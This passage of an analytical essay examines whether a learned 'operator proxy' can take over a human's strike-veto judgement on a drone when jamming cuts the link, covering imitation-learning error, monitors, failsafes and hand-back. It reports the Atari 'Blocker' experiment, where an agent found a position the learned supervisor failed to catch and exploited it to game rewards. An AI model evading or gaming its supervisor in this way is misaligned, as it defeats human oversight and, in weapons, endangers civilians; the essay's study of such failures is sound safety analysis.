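A commander can easily inspect and change such a setting, as with a written limit. But the setting copies a person's decisions less closely, since two medics who care equally about fairness may still treat different patients first. A medic deciding whom to treat also does not have to judge whether someone is a lawful target, as a weapon operator does.

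### Language models as stand-ins for particular people

Language models offer another way to copy individuals, because they can draw on interviews and written explanations as well as past choices. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and built an AI agent of each person from the transcript. The agents predicted the participants' answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is a fair way to score a copy because it accounts for people's inconsistency.

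*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) later reported weaker results from 19 studies comparing people with language-model "twins" built from detailed personal data. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but so were generic characters built from demographic facts alone. Across the studies, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. As with the pilots who nearly always landed, a model can score well when most people answer alike without learning much about the individual.

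Wargames come closer to military judgement. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the human teams broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its choices. Unlike a proxy, the models had not been trained on these players' past decisions, so the result is mainly evidence against using an off-the-shelf language model with a description of the operator. The teams were also deciding national strategy, which allows far more time for discussion than a drone's final approach.

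Today's best models are much stronger than those in these studies and may well need fewer examples to learn how a person decides. They could recognise the stretchers outside the barn and connect them with a rule about medical sites, which Cognitive Shadow's decision trees could do only if someone had already entered the stretchers as an input. But a stronger model still can't use information from a telephone call it never received, or determine which of two experienced operators it should follow.

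The model also has to fit on the weapon, because jamming cuts off the data centre along with the operator. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to 4 bits. The Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, the computer on the drone in BAE Systems Bofors's test, has at most 8 gigabytes of memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed the same way, would need about 4 gigabytes, leaving the rest for the camera, navigation and other functions. Larger aircraft and ships can carry computers with more memory.

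Engineers can partly get around this limit by using a large model on the ground to train a small one for the flight. The small model may reproduce common decisions well but fail on rare ones, so engineers would have to test the rare ones separately. Memory is hardly a constraint for narrow tasks, since a decision tree like those in Cognitive Shadow runs on almost any computer. Recorded decisions are harder to get. At the earlier example's rate of 5 interventions per 1,000 moments, engineers would have to record 20,000 moments to collect 100 interventions, and only a few of those interventions might involve a clinic or a similar site.

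## Whether copied judgement holds up once the link is lost

Cognitive Shadow and similar tools scored well on cases that resembled their training data, but an operator proxy would have to work just after jamming has changed the conditions. Jamming can simultaneously cause several distribution shifts, which are differences between the situations in a model's training and those it encounters in use.

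One difficulty comes from the operator's absence. While she supervises the drone, she corrects problems early, so the proxy learns mostly from situations that a competent person has kept under control. In the invented mission, she switched models soon after the labels began to flicker. The record therefore has no example of the drone flying over woodland on model A for another ten minutes, which is what would happen if the proxy missed the switch.

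Jamming can also deprive the drone of satellite navigation, reports from other drones, and the camera angles the operator would have chosen. Engineers can train a model to cope with such losses by randomly hiding some of its inputs, but this doesn't restore the missing information. Training data will also be scarce for the last stretch of flight towards a well-defended target, because jamming there often cuts off the operator before she makes the decisions that the proxy should copy.

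The enemy adds situations of its own, such as decoys, and may choose when the jamming starts. Feldman and colleagues give the example of Antigonus Gonatas's siege of Megara in 266 BC, when the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them on fire and drove them at his war elephants. The elephants panicked and the siege collapsed. Afterwards Antigonus housed pigs among his elephants. Feldman and colleagues conclude that a good model can generalise within its training but is "unlikely to generalize outside of it". They were writing about the AI that fights, but the proxy is also a learned model, and they give no reason why it would do better.

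### How small errors add up

A model that acts alone partly creates the situations it faces next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how many extra mistakes this can cause. Suppose a model averages e mistakes per decision in the situations its expert reached, and then makes T decisions by itself. If a mistake has no effect on later situations, the expected number of mistakes is eT. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1, or one mistake every ten missions on average.

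Now suppose that a single mistake takes the model into unfamiliar situations, where it gets everything wrong. The chance of making any mistake during the mission is at most eT, and one mistake can spoil at most all T decisions. The expected number is therefore at most

eT × T = eT²

In the example this is 10 mistakes, a hundred times as many as before. The total reaches 10 only if the errors come at the start, with the model getting its first decision wrong in one mission out of ten. If they are spread evenly, the first mistake comes about halfway through on average, and the total is about 5. A proxy could be closer to the worst case than most models, because it makes its first decision alone just after its conditions have changed.

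The usual example is a model that steers a car slightly too far to the left. The camera then shows a view that no good driver produces, and the model's next steering decision is worse. A proxy's mistakes can also change what it sees next. If it lets a wrong attack through, smoke covers the road and people run towards the wreck. If it fails to replace a confused model, the drone may fly somewhere the operator would have avoided. But a proxy that can only veto attacks has less influence over what it sees, because a wrong veto usually leaves the drone flying over the same road. Its expected number of mistakes should therefore be closer to eT, which is another argument for limiting a proxy to a veto.

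### When the worst case applies

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, have since worked out more precisely when errors multiply. They analysed the training objective from the previous section, which makes the recorded decisions as probable as possible. They assumed that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and applies the same rules throughout the task. Under those conditions, a mission twice as long needs about twice as many recordings for the same total error, whereas the older analysis implied four times as many. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the model's performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task grew longer.

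A proxy is unlikely to meet the first condition, because operators use information that it never receives. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors can grow with the length of the task when no version of the model can match the expert, for instance because the expert knew more. This can happen even if a better version of the model exists that training fails to find. A different method avoids the growth in principle but needs an impractical amount of computation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) likewise derives an upper limit on error that grows with T² when only the expert sees some of the relevant information. A copy can therefore get steadily worse on its own when the record leaves out something the operator knew, such as the telephone call about farm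 machinery.

The results are worse for continuous actions, such as the angle of a control stick. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a simple imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. In one simulation, the learned controllers ended up doing worse than random inputs or no input. More complex controllers reduce the problem, for example by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking). Recording experts in a wider range of situations also reduces it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both methods.

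These results apply mainly to the battlefield AI that steers the drone, since a proxy chooses among a few options, such as allowing an attack or switching models. But the steering AI's errors give the proxy more to correct. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports that frequent replanning often stops an error from growing but rarely makes it shrink. It recommends training recovery explicitly, by pushing the model off course and teaching it to get back, because ordinary imitation doesn't reliably teach this.

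### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The standard remedy for compounding error is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). Engineers first train a model on the expert's recordings and then let the model act. For each situation the model got into, the expert labels the right decision. The engineers add these labels to the old data, retrain the model and repeat. After several rounds, the data cover the situations the model tends to create, including those that follow its mistakes.

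The benefit depends on whether an expert could recover from a mistake. Let u be the most harm, measured in mistakes, that one wrong decision can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The expected extra harm is then at most uTe, where e is now the error rate in the situations that the learner reaches. If u is 3, the example gives 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 instead of 10. If one mistake can ruin the whole mission, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. A proxy that switches to the wrong model can switch back, but it can't undo a strike on a civilian van.

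DAgger can work even when the expert sees more than the learner. In such tests in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), it performed best on every task where the same action always had the same effect, but a battlefield is much less predictable than those tasks.

DAgger needs an expert who can see the situations the learner gets into, and a proxy loses that expert when its link is lost. Operators could label the drone's recordings after it returns, but this helps only on later flights. It also leaves out drones that crashed or blew up, so the worst decisions may be missing from the new data. In a rehearsal, an instructor can cut the link between the proxy and its operator and keep watching over a separate channel.

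### Copying the wrong cue

A model can also predict a person's decisions well by relying on something that merely accompanied them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a basic problem in the field. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every training run but fails when somebody moves the bowl.

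An operator's own behaviour can give the proxy a misleading cue. Suppose she always zooms in on a vehicle before stopping an attack on it. The proxy may learn that a zoomed picture means "stop", because that predicts her decisions almost perfectly. Once the link is lost, nobody zooms in, so the proxy never stops an attack. Tests with the link working would not reveal the fault, because she would still be zooming in.

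A common failure is that the model learns to repeat the expert's previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Suppose the proxy records a decision ten times a second and the operator holds back an attack for 20 seconds, producing 200 consecutive records marked "stop". A model that repeats the last decision is wrong only when the stop begins and when it ends, so it is right about 99 per cent of the time. Once the link is lost, it would never begin a stop, and if the link failed during a stop, it would never end it.

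Proposed remedies try to break the false connection. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises one approach, in which engineers train models on different assumptions about which inputs matter, then run targeted experiments to find the right one. For the drone, a tester could zoom the camera in and out at random and see whether the proxy's decisions change. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look to steer the model's attention during training. The Navy team that modelled Triton operators tracked their eyes, so such records can be collected. The records would show, for example, that an operator looked at the stretchers outside a barn.

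### A model that took over from its human supervisor

The experiment closest to an operator proxy used Atari video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an AI agent to learn to play without ever making certain catastrophic moves. The agent used reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favouring those that earn points, so it would normally have to make a bad move to learn that the move was bad. To prevent this, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked any catastrophic move the agent was about to make. The agent received a penalty for each blocked move.

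The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which moves the person would block. The person left, and the Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set a low threshold for blocking, accepting that the Blocker would also stop some harmless moves.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None occurred |
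| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None occurred |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

In Pong, the same Blocker also worked on agents that had played no part in its training. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still stopped it every time. But the forbidden zone is just a region of the screen, and a programmer could have kept agents out of it with a simple rule. Road Runner is more like a proxy's work because the bird can die in more varied ways, though mostly by touching the Coyote that chases it.

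With the first Blocker for Road Runner, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found that it could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, so the agent instead ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote. The Blocker probably missed this because that position looked unlike the rest of the game.

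The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker using the same method. Deaths fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000. The labels recorded human decisions, so armed forces that train proxies would have a strong reason to check their operators' logs for mistakes.

Much as in the 2024 proposal, a person supervised an AI in Road Runner, a model learned from the interventions, and the model took over. The main difference is that on a battlefield an enemy would deliberately look for the supervisor's weaknesses. The Road Runner agent found one by trial and error over millions of frames, which an AI that doesn't learn in flight would not do. The Blocker was also a very small network, and a current vision model would probably recognise the Coyote in any corner. The death rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a modern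 proxy would perform. The long quiet period before the failure is more relevant, since a proxy could also pass months of tests before encountering an input that makes it fail.

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. An operator can stop a strike that late, but a drone defending a bridge may have made the decisive positioning mistake several minutes earlier.

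The experiment also supports having a separate supervisor. In comparison runs, the agent was heavily penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them, and it never stopped. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would repeat a bad move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An AI that keeps learning can forget a lesson it seemed to have learned, so training the battlefield AI to behave well may not replace supervision.

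Human time was the greatest obstacle to using the method on harder tasks. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as

C = t × ρ × N

where C is the total time, t is the time a person needs per frame, ρ is the number of frames for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days.

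A proxy has the same difficulty, because as the battlefield AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the proxy to learn from. The operators would be watching anyway, so not all of the labour is extra, but collecting enough mistakes could take a long time. One suggestion in the paper is to use agents that seek out catastrophes. For weapons, engineers could put a poor battlefield AI into the simulator and let operators correct it.

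### Learning from interventions since 2017

*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018), from the US Army Research Laboratory and Texas A&M University, proposes training a machine in four stages. A person first demonstrates the task, then lets the machine try and intervenes when necessary. Later the person only rates its performance, and finally the machine practises alone, using a model of what the person values. The researchers considered interventions insufficient by themselves for complex tasks, citing the human time required in the Atari experiment.

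Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, tested the first two stages on a simulated quadrotor landing on a small platform on a vehicle. A person flew some landings, then let a neural network fly and held down a joystick trigger to take over when it went wrong. The network retrained on each correction straight away. For the same amount of human interaction, a network trained on both demonstrations and interventions landed more successfully than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it needed 32 per cent less data on average. Interventions are efficient because, as in DAgger, they show the learner what to do in situations it has got itself into. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, later combined this training with reinforcement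 learning and found that the combined method learned faster than leading methods of the time.

Robots have since improved with such training. *Recova* (2026) reports that DAgger raised a robot's average success rate on a set of handling tasks from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent, and that adding recovery skills raised it to 87.5 per cent. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later session with four workstations running at once, the robots completed 22 of 31 attempts without help, so they still needed people.

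Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, went further and gave most of the supervisor's job to a learned agent. It watches a robot arm that is still learning and decides when to step in, what form of help to give and when to hand back control. Across five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, the arm succeeded 89.67 per cent of the time, with a human intervention rate of 0.77 per cent. With human supervision, the success rate was 83.67 per cent and the intervention rate was 54.03 per cent.

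This is good evidence that software can supervise other software, but weaker evidence for a proxy, because the agent learned mainly from whether the arm succeeded at its task and did not copy a supervisor. It is easy to check whether a towel has been folded, but nobody may ever find out whether a cancelled strike would have been lawful. Lin and colleagues also kept a person ready to override the system.

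Much of the other recent work also relies on a person who can step in. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) note that general-purpose robots perform worse in unfamiliar settings, and have the robot call for human help when its progress stalls. A jammed drone could still detect that it was in trouble, but it could not reach an operator for help.

The quality of the interventions varies too. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, treats human corrections as a mixture of good and bad examples. *BEE* (2026) uses a model to predict how people would correct a robot and how consistent their corrections would be. The robot follows the human closely where people are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. It succeeded in 91.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 57.5 per cent for the better of two rival methods. A robot can use that freedom safely because it finds out whether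 its solution worked. A proxy usually couldn't find this out, so it would do better to hold back than to improvise where operators are inconsistent.

Air combat is closer to the conditions a proxy would face. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, argue that a policy learned from a fixed set of recordings can hardly cope with opponents who keep changing their behaviour. They combined imitation with practice in a simulator, and their aircraft won up to 100 per cent of its fights. However, the opponent only flew straight ahead, weaved or circled. The result supports adding practice to imitation, but provides little evidence about how the aircraft would perform against an enemy who studies it and adapts.

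### Robots that finish what an operator began

Engineers who control robots over slow or noisy links make more modest use of copied behaviour. DexROV, a European project on underwater robots, faced delays that often made direct control impractical. *Small Variance Asymptotics for Non-Parametric Online Robot Learning* (2016) describes a method developed for the project. A model learns from the operator's demonstrations, recognises which movement the operator is trying to make and completes it at the robot's end. The examples were following a target with a screwdriver and hooking a carabiner. In related work, Havoutis and colleagues applied the method to "hot-stabbing" (plugging a connector into underwater equipment).

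These robots show that learned behaviour can compensate for a poor connection, but a person has already decided what the robot should do. This makes them more like a drone with target lock than one with a proxy. The carabiner a robot handles also won't turn out to be something else halfway through the movement, whereas a weapon's target could turn out to be an ambulance.

Where the software runs also matters. *Intelligent Mode-switching Framework for Teleoperation* (2024) describes an agent that runs at the operator's end and switches between remote control and autonomy, reducing the load on the communication link by up to half. That placement is sensible when the link is slow or crowded, but jamming would cut the robot off from the agent that decides when it should act alone.

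### A simulated team under uncertainty

Feldman and colleagues want the proxy and its operators to learn together during operations. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled that kind of partnership mathematically. In their example, a person and an AI jointly assess proportionality during an hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The attack could also disrupt hospitals. The equations describe how the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding, trust and the AI's authority affect one another.

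In Maathuis and Cools's simulation, both partners learned at first and the AI gained authority. But under high uncertainty, trust collapsed and the AI's authority fell sharply. The proportionality score was positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, which was too little to go ahead, and the researchers call the balance "fragile". They chose the numbers themselves and no people took part, so the results reflect their assumptions rather than how a real team would behave.

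They did not simulate a lost link, but their equations indicate what it would do. The AI's competence, A, changes at the rate

dA/dt = αF − βσ

where F is the feedback it receives from the person, σ is the uncertainty of the surroundings, and α and β are positive constants. Jamming reduces F to zero, so only the negative term remains and competence declines for as long as the link is down. The decline is faster in more uncertain surroundings. Their model also takes authority away from the AI as uncertainty rises, while a proxy gains authority when jamming starts, just as its surroundings become harder to judge.

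### Teaching reasons as well as decisions

A record of stopped attacks shows what an operator decided but not why. Saunders and colleagues suggested adding explanations of what made an action catastrophic, which might produce a more robust copy of the operator's judgement from fewer examples. An operator who stops an attack could say "stretchers by the barn", and the proxy would then be less likely to link her decision to the weather or the camera's zoom.

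Saunders and colleagues did not test this idea, and operators' explanations may be unreliable. A person with tacit skill can invent a plausible reason afterwards, which the proxy would then learn. Still, recording spoken reasons during an exercise takes little effort, and engineers could compare proxies trained with and without them in situations new to both.

### Rehearsing with the link cut

Supporters of the proxy can answer many of these objections with a training plan. During exercises, instructors cut the link without warning and leave the proxy in charge. The operator watches over a separate channel, ready to stop the drone, and records what she would have done at each decision. Engineers then retrain the proxy and repeat the exercise, which makes the plan a form of DAgger with a safety override. The exercises would expose a proxy that depended on the operator's zoom, because she would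 no longer be controlling the camera.

Such rehearsals could be paced like the tests of Lin and colleagues' robot arm. Their system regularly withdraws all assistance for a short period to test how well the arm does alone. The period grows longer after several successes in a row and shrinks after a safety failure. A proxy could start with one-minute blackouts in open country and work up to half an hour near a town.

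Rehearsals can also include a red team, people who play the enemy and try to trick the proxy into allowing a wrongful strike. Each trick that worked would become training data, but a red team can only try the tricks it thinks of. If a proxy gets through 300 varied rehearsed blackouts without a serious mistake, its instructors can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 1 in 100 blackouts. This holds only if real blackouts resemble the rehearsed ones, and an enemy will try to make them different.

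If the operator labels attacks with the help of a telephone call or another drone's camera, the proxy is trained to match decisions it cannot reproduce. During a rehearsed blackout, she should therefore see only what the proxy sees and decide from that alone. She would probably stop more attacks than usual, so a proxy trained on those decisions would be more cautious than she is with a working link and would miss some targets she would have attacked.

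## When the proxy takes over, when it must stop, and how an enemy can exploit both

In a rehearsal, the instructor cuts the link and so knows when the proxy takes over, but on a battlefield the drone's software has to detect when the operator has lost contact, when she is back, and when the proxy should stop altogether. Feldman and colleagues have the proxy take over when remote operators "cannot maintain supervisory control", but they do not say how the drone would determine this.

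### Detecting that the operator has lost contact

One way to decide when the proxy takes over is a heartbeat, a short signed message that the operator's station sends several times a second. The proxy takes over if none arrives for a set time. If the limit is 10 seconds, a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres with nobody supervising it. A limit of 2 seconds cuts that to 50 metres, but any hill that blocks the signal for longer than that also causes a takeover.

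An intermittent link is harder to handle. If contact fails for 3 seconds, returns for 2 and fails again, authority could pass back and forth several times during one attack, which engineers call chatter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) mentions a remedy called hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for switching in each direction. For example, the proxy might take over after 2 seconds of silence but return control only after 15 seconds of unbroken contact.

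Another approach is to bridge short communication gaps with predictions. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) describes a drone that returns to its carrier. When messages from the carrier stop, the drone uses a prediction of the carrier's state, and it aborts if the gap lasts too long. Prediction is reasonable for a carrier, which moves smoothly, but an operator may suddenly decide to stop an attack.

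Jamming can also delay a command without blocking it. An order to attack might arrive 5 seconds late, after the target truck has pulled up outside a clinic. If every command carries the time it was sent, the drone can ignore attack orders more than 2 seconds old but still obey an order to stop, however late it arrives. The operator's veto should therefore override the proxy's decisions even after the proxy has taken over.

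The link may also fail in only one direction. If commands get through but video doesn't, the drone keeps receiving heartbeats from an operator who can't see anything. Her station would have to report whether she is receiving video as well as whether she is there.

A false report that communications are lost is the hardest case to rule out. A broken antenna or loose cable on the drone can produce the same silence as a jammer, so the proxy could take control of an armed drone that nobody is jamming. A digital signature can prove that a message came from the operator, but the drone cannot verify that she sent no message. A second receiver on another frequency would catch some of these faults.

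### Giving control back

When the link returns, the operator may know nothing about the previous 15 minutes. The best-studied comparison is a driver who retakes control from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one analysis it cites, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to retake control, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically took far longer than the rest.

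These times end at the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake, which doesn't show that the driver has understood the traffic. A driver can also look out of the window, whereas a weapon operator depends on what the link delivers. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* similarly argues that people who supervise automated vehicles from a distance start out of the loop and lose time working out what is wrong before they can intervene.

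In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how people step in when automation misses something. They had 204 students supervise simulated air traffic with software that missed 6 of 30 potential conflicts between aircraft. For half the students, the software resolved the other conflicts itself, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft that might come too close. The first group resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the second but was 12.1 seconds slower to do so, enough time for a drone at 90 kilometres an hour to fly about 300 metres.

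Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well the students understood the situation, but they cite an earlier meta-analysis in which people were less aware and less able to resume manual work when automation did more. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The students watched their screens throughout, so an operator whose screen has been blank would probably need longer than they did to resume control.

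Better records could shorten the delay. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, discuss an AI "fallback operator" that would run a port when its human supervisors lose their connection. They want control to pass gradually, with the AI flagging decisions it made on incomplete data and keeping a log that people can review. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a test of two aids for people who return to several drones after a distraction: a short playback of recent events and a timeline with bookmarks. In the invented mission, such a timeline would start with the attack at minute 20.

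Hand-back is safer if the operator regains the power to stop the drone with the first valid message, but resumes responsibility for supervising it only when she confirms that she has reviewed the log. Until then, the drone should start no new attacks. Hobbs and colleagues would call this a latched design, because the system stays in its protective state until it meets a separate release condition. An unlatched system switches back as soon as the original problem clears.

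Learned software can also perform worse after a change of control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone whose navigation model keeps a running memory of the traffic around it. Another controller sometimes temporarily overrode the model. After the model regained control, the drone was more likely to collide, because the override had filled the model's memory with the results of manoeuvres it had not chosen. The best of three models redesigned to account for interruptions reduced these collisions by 74 per cent.

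A proxy on the passive level is in a similar position, since it makes predictions that nobody acts on and then suddenly gains authority. The simulated drone flew at constant speed in two dimensions, so the 74 per cent figure is poor evidence about weapons. But engineers could easily check for the same weakness by comparing a proxy's decisions in its first minute in charge with its later ones.

### The failsafe in the 2024 proposal

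Feldman and colleagues include the rule-based failsafe because they accept that a proxy may stray from its task and from the rules of engagement. The failsafe would be triggered by preset criteria for how the AI is behaving and how long it has operated without a human. For example, it might withdraw the weapon from the battle area if information is ambiguous or contradictory.

The time limit is the easiest part to build, since it needs only a clock, and it caps the number of decisions the proxy can get wrong. Armed forces could set it no longer than the longest blackout the proxy has handled well in rehearsal. The clock should restart only when the operator confirms that she is supervising again. If any contact could reset it, a link that returned for two seconds every ten minutes would let the proxy control the drone all afternoon without the operator ever catching up.

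The rule that weapons should disengage when many models show the same anomaly is harder to apply under jamming. Drones have to exchange data to find out what share of the swarm is behaving oddly, and the jammer may have cut the links between them too. A drone could compare the models it carries, but if it has only three, one anomalous model is already a third of them. A decoy that fools every model without producing any unusual activity also would not trigger the rule. Feldman and colleagues do not specify what counts as "a significant portion" of the models or how long the time limit should be.

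### A simple controller behind a complex one

Aircraft engineers have a well-tested design of this general kind, called Auto GCAS. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

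Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a system and overrides its main controller before the system does something unsafe. In one version, the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches to a simple backup controller that engineers can check thoroughly. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The main controller can be a human pilot or a neural network that nobody can fully verify.

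The monitor needs a boundary that it can calculate. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at speed v, the wall is at distance d, and the drone can slow down by at most a. It can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad

If a drone can brake at 10 metres per second squared and a wall is 45 metres away, its speed must not exceed 30 metres per second. A monitor applies the brakes just before the drone reaches that limit. Engineers don't have to know why the neural network was flying too fast, and they can replace it without repeating the safety analysis. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues call this separating capability from authority in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

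The failsafe in Feldman and colleagues' 2024 proposal resembles the backup controller but has a different trigger. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain, whereas the failsafe would respond to the AI's behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of danger. A model's activity can look normal before an unlawful strike and unusual when it correctly identifies an unfamiliar vehicle. Zheng and colleagues want the monitor to check conditions that engineers have verified and limits they have found by testing, rather than rely on an anomaly detector alone. They add that a threshold chosen by testing is not a formal guarantee.

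Simplex would suit several of a weapon's limits well, including altitude, fuel, the edge of the permitted area and time since the last confirmed contact. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the backup typically stops the system or performs other simple, safe operations, but engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

### Why proportionality is different

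Engineers write a safety limit as a quantity that must never fall below zero. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, Hobbs and colleagues use the distance between them minus 30. A similar limit for proportionality would be

A − H ≥ 0

where H is the civilian harm expected from an attack and A is the most civilian harm that its expected military advantage could justify, measured on the same scale. No such scale exists. The drone's camera also can't count the people in a cellar, and the value of destroying a truck depends on a battle that a cut-off drone can no longer follow. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reaches the same conclusion, that distinction and proportionality are hard to turn into constraints because they are hard to assess in the first place.

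*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the law also requires a judgement about every attack. A boundary that is right for one truck may be wrong for the next one on the same road. Zheng and colleagues find a milder form of this problem in civilian requirements such as "select a safe landing site", which become precise only when someone specifies the context.

The backup controller is less of a problem because it can always choose not to attack, which is acceptable as far as proportionality is concerned. However, it has no reliable way to tell when to make that choice. Designers can set limits on measurable substitutes, such as the distance to a clinic or the number of people in view, but a strike within all those limits could still kill a family in a cellar.

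### How often the failsafe would be wrong

A failsafe that checks the proxy constantly has many opportunities to raise a false alarm. Suppose it checks once a second for 20 minutes, each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and any alarm sends the drone home. It makes 1,200 checks, so the chance of at least one false withdrawal is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

False alarms would end about 70 per cent of flights. Cutting that to 1 per cent would require no more than about one false alarm in every 120,000 checks.

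Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the failsafe's threshold, but it will then miss more real dangers. Suppose its anomaly score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 in normal flight and on 4 in a dangerous situation. The table shows the effect of three thresholds.

| Score that triggers withdrawal | False alarms per check | Flights with a false withdrawal | Dangers missed in a single check |
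|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 18% |
| 3.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 39% |
| 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 | 1% | 62% |

A danger that lasts several seconds gives the failsafe more than one chance to detect it. Designers could also require two alarms in a row. With the first threshold, this would cut false withdrawals to about 0.1 per cent of flights but would lower the chance of detecting a danger that lasts only two checks from 97 to 67 per cent.

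All these figures assume that the checks are independent, which they probably aren't. A patch of smoke can disturb ten checks in a row. If false alarms come in runs of ten but still affect 0.1 per cent of checks overall, only about 11 per cent of flights would have a false alarm. Requiring two alarms in a row would then help very little. Jamming may also raise the false-alarm rate by cutting off satellite navigation and other data that the models use.

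False alarms matter partly because people stop using systems that raise them. The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary climb would probably make pilots switch the system off. A commander whose drones returned from seven flights in ten without achieving anything would be tempted to do the same.

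The best way to make false alarms less disruptive is to make the response milder. Zheng and colleagues distinguish switching to the backup from shielding, which blocks an unsafe action and leaves the main controller in charge. If an alarm merely held back attacks until the next clear check, the 1,200 checks would cause a little over one second of delay per flight on average. The failsafe could order withdrawal only if an alarm persisted for, say, 30 seconds. This would be much better than sending the drone home at the first anomaly, although it would need a way to break off an attack already under way.

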